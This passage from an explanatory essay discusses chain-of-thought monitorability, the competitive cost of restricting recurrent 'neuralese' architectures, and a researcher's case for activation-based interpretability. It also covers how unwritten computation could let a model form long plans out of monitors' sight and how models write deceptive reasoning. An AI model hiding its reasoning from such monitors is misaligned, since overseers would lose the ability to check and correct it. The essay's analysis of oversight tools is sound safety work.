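The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that would have to follow its advice, recommends that developers, all else being equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods can provide similar insight. But that condition rarely holds. Fortune (2026), for example, notes that recurrent depth can make models considerably more efficient at a time when many businesses are complaining about the cost of the most advanced ones.

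A company that gave up this saving alone would have to charge more or accept lower profits, and it would lose customers to competitors without improving overall safety. The monitorability tax that OpenAI described for smaller models creates a similar problem. This competitive disadvantage is the main argument for a joint commitment or a legal rule over voluntary restraint by one company.

It is unclear how large the sacrifice would be. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* accepts that latent reasoning is more powerful in the limit, but points out that deep recurrent models may respond more slowly, and that considerable effort had not yet produced one that worked at scale. If Astra does use recurrence, that last point is out of date for shallow loops, but it may still hold for the designs that would damage monitoring most. If so, companies would give up little at present under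 a rule that banned only those designs, which is a good reason to adopt it before anyone depends on them.

### Investing in activations instead

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, thinks this effort has the wrong goal. At a workshop on CoT monitorability in July 2026, he heard some participants call for a ban on recurrent architectures and found wide interest in getting models to put all their computation into words. He argues that this can't work because a model already does a great deal of computation in the forward pass over the input, and each later pass that produces its written reasoning may do far more than the tokens express.

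He also doubts that reasoning will stay readable. Developers adopted chain of thought because it improved performance, and its usefulness for monitoring was luck. If the two goals conflict, he expects developers to choose performance. He finds it inconsistent to predict rapid progress in AI while taking comfort in how bad current models are at writing deceptive reasoning. He would rather accept that models compute without writing, and develop better tools for examining their internal states.

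Potts admits that, as an interpretability researcher, he could be expected to favour interpretability, and he isn't confident that the existing tools will be good enough. The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders give only partial and sometimes misleading readings, so a developer who gave up readable text today would be relying on tools that don't yet exist.

Potts's argument is strongest for quick decisions. Restricting the architecture would not reveal why the hiring model wrote about leadership, and editing its activations did reduce the bias. The argument is weaker as a case against limiting recurrence, because such limits only need to stop a model from forming long plans between two written tokens, and they can do that even if it doesn't verbalise everything. Potts considers CoT monitoring useful at present, and keeping unwritten computation shallow would give interpretability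 researchers more time and an easier system to study.
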